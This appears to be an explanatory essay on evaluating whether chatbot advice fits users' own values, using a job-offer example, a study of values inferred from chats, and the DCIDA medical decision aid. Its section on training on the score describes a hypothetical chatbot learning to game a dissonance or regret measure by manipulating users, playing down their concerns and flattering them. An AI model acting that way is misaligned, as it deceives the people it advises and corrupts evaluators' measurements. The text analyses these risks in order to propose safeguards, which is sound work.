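A list of broad values, such as the 57-item PVQ-RR, would suit any decision, but broad values rarely identify an option. If the user with the job offer cares a lot about security, she might take the job because it pays more or stay because her parents would help her in a crisis.

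#### Goals that users write

Before getting any advice, the user could write down up to five things she wants from the decision, rate each from 0 to 10 and mark which option it favours.

| Her goal | Importance | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| See my parents every week | 9 | Staying |
| More interesting work | 8 | Moving |
| Earn more | 7 | Moving |

A researcher can calculate a dissonance score from this without knowing anything about her field or her family. If she moves, only her goal of seeing her parents counts against the choice, so her score is 9. If she stays, the other two goals count against it, and her score is 7.5.

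Each user's list of goals will be different, so comparing one user's score of 9 with another's 6 would mean little. But if users write their goals before the researcher randomly assigns each of them to an adviser, the lists should be similar on average in each group, and the researcher can compare the groups' average scores.

The method relies on users to remember what matters to them and to describe it usefully. A goal such as "be happy" is too vague to favour either option. A user may also be wrong about which option serves a goal. If rents in the new city are twice what she thinks, moving may leave her with less money, and good advice would correct her mistake. The researcher should therefore keep her original importance ratings but check the last column against the facts.

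#### Values inferred from conversation

Many users won't fill in a form, but they do tell chatbots about their lives. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether a language model could work out people's values from ordinary conversation. They recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal contacts. Over several weeks, participants sent an average of about 159 messages each to Day, a friendly chatbot whose instructions did not mention values.

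Participants also filled in the PVQ-RR. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same questionnaire on that person's behalf, using its scale from 1 to 6. The model's answers matched the person's own 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. But if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, random guesses would come within one point about 44% of the time, and answering 4 to every question would do so half the time.

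Participants then compared two charts of their values without knowing which came from their own answers and which from the model's. Fifteen of the 20 thought the chart based on their own answers represented them better. The other five preferred the model's, in some cases because they had misread questions on the survey. One thought Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of a scale, and said she would answer more decisively next time, as the model had.

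The model's mistakes would cause serious problems in a test of advice. One participant rated his country's security and stability 5 out of 6 for importance, but the model rated it 2 because he had never talked about it. A user who asks about a job offer may talk mostly about the salary because she is unsure about it, and hardly mention her parents because she has no doubt that they matter. A model that treats silence as indifference would wrongly conclude that she cares more about the salary than about her parents.

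The model also gave too much weight to small details. It rated one man low on wanting to be wealthy, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab.

Participants could read the model's reasons for each answer, and these sometimes changed how they saw themselves. One man, whom the model had rated low on national security, decided that the rating was right, saying "I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a view he held because the explanation was fluent. A user's approval of the values a model has inferred for her is therefore weak evidence that they are correct.

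Yun and colleagues aimed to study how people judge such inferences, not to measure the best a model could do. Their participants talked about daily life rather than a decision, so a model that interviewed people about a specific choice might do better. Still, goals that users write themselves seem the best basis for a score. A model could suggest goals the user may have forgotten, as long as she writes her own list first and sees the remark that prompted each suggestion. The researcher should record the suggested goals separately from the user's own.

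### One model in three roles

Using one model to infer the user's values, advise her and judge whether her choice fits them would save money. But a mistake about her values would then affect both the advice and the grade, so the grade could not be used to detect it.

Suppose a chatbot advises 100 people with job offers, and everyone follows its advice. It infers the values of 70 correctly and recommends the option that suits them. It wrongly infers that the other 30 care most about their careers and recommends moving, when their own ratings favour staying. All 100 choices count as matches if the chatbot grades them against the values it inferred, but only 70 do if a researcher grades them against what people wrote beforehand.

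Using another company's model as the judge would be of limited help. Arunasalam and colleagues found that models often differed from one another, but all six differed from people on most tasks. Two models could both underrate the same goal for different reasons.

The safest approach is to grade without a model. If the user has rated her goals and marked which option each one favours, the researcher can calculate which option best matches them. If her answers are too vague for that, people who don't know which adviser she had should interpret them. A model could do this for a large trial, but the researcher would need to check its judgements against people's, and especially against what the users themselves meant.

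### Training on the score

A developer may want to train a chatbot to improve its score. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the developer rewards replies that lead to better scores, which makes the model more likely to produce similar replies. If manipulating users raises the score, the model can learn to manipulate them without anyone intending it.

If a chatbot accepts the user's own ratings of her goals, the lowest dissonance score it can get is 7.5, when she stays. But if the developer uses ratings she gives after the conversation, a chatbot could persuade her that her parents will manage perfectly well, so that she lowers their rating from 9 to 4. It would then get a score of 4 when she moves. Training would favour this chatbot, which played down her concern, over one that took it seriously.

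A chatbot could similarly manipulate a measure of regret. After she moves, it could tell her every week how brave she was. She might then agree more strongly that the decision was wise, and her score on the Decision Regret Scale would fall even if her life in the new city had not improved. Changing the subject whenever she mentioned her old home would also improve the chatbot's result.

This is an argument about incentives, and none of these experiments measured the effect. Yun and colleagues give the closest warning, using "weaponized empathy" to describe responses that sound caring but serve to steer people or extract information from them. Their chatbot had no such purpose, and they base the warning on what participants imagined could go wrong.

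Using only baseline ratings would stop a chatbot from improving its score by changing the user's ratings afterwards, but it would not make the score safe to train on. The dissonance score ignores benefits, so a chatbot trained on it would learn to ignore them too. It would learn to recommend staying, because staying's score of 7.5 is better than moving's 9, even if moving would transform her working life and she would miss only a few visits to her parents.

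Several safeguards would make abuse harder:

- Someone other than the developer collects the user's goals before she first talks to the chatbot about the decision.
- The developer trains on different decisions from those in the test, and doesn't see the test questions.
- The researcher reports how far ratings moved alongside how well choices fit, and reads the conversations in which users' concerns fell most.
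- Before she commits to a choice, the user sees her original ratings beside her new ones and says which she stands by.
- An outsider asks about regret, and the chatbot doesn't raise the decision with her before then.

None of these protections is complete. A developer who never trains on the score but tests ten versions and releases the highest-scoring one is still selecting for whatever raises the score. The more often developers use a test to choose between versions, the more often researchers need to replace its questions and check the chosen versions in some other way.

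### Steering people towards what fits

If a chatbot knows what the user wants, it could simply steer her towards the option that fits. Bansback, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*, built a medical decision aid that does this. It works as follows:

1. The user divides 100 points among the features of a treatment, such as how well it works and how convenient it is. These are the weights.
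2. The program describes the features, starting with the one she gave most weight, and she rates each option on each feature. These ratings become scores from 0 to 100.
3. The program multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results for each option.
4. A summary table puts her most important features at the top in the widest rows, uses lighter shading for the options she rated higher, and preselects the option with the highest total. She can choose another.

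Suppose a man with sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, is choosing between a breathing machine and a mouthpiece. He scores the machine 90 for effectiveness and 30 for convenience, and the mouthpiece 60 and 70.

| His weights (effectiveness, convenience) | Machine | Mouthpiece | Preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40 | 66 | 64 | Machine |
| 55, 45 | 63 | 64.5 | Mouthpiece |

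Bansback and colleagues tested the DCIDA on 20 healthy volunteers, who imagined having one of three conditions. Each used an ordinary decision aid and then the DCIDA. With the DCIDA, the share of time they spent looking at the feature they cared about most rose from 18% to 30%, and their average uncertainty score fell from 50 to 38. Seven of the 20 changed their preferred option.

Bansback and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether those seven made better choices. Everyone used the ordinary aid first, so some may have changed their minds because they had more time to think.

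The best argument for this kind of steering is that no adviser can avoid influencing people. Something has to come first on a page, and the volunteers looked longer at whatever was at the top. It seems better to order the information by what the user cares about than to use whatever order the designer happened to choose. Many people also struggle to weigh six features of three treatments in their heads, and a sum based on their own ratings can help.

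But in the example, moving five points from effectiveness to convenience changes the preselected treatment, and few people know their priorities that precisely. The sum also lets enough of one thing make up for the lack of another. If the user with the job offer won't live more than an hour from her parents, no salary makes up for living farther away, and a weight can't express that. Users of the DCIDA also set weights before they see detailed facts, and Bansback and colleagues cite research suggesting that this can be too early.

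Another objection to preselection is that it works partly by exploiting people's tendency to leave things as they are. Bansback and colleagues say they wanted to use decision analysis "more covertly" than tools that announce the best option, since critics consider those tools paternalistic. Hiding the influence seems worse, because the user can't challenge a calculation she doesn't know about. An open version would tell her which option scored highest and by how much, show how her weights produced the result, and let her change them. When the totals are as close as 66 and 64, it should preselect nothing.

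Concordance is a poor test even when the chatbot steers users openly, because the chatbot has already used their ratings to choose what to recommend. A researcher could instead randomly assign people to see the same calculation with or without a preselected option. Two weeks later, before anyone has acted on their choice, the researcher could ask them to choose again from a blank page. If people who saw a preselected option switched more often than the others, the preselection probably pushed some of them into choices they did not want.
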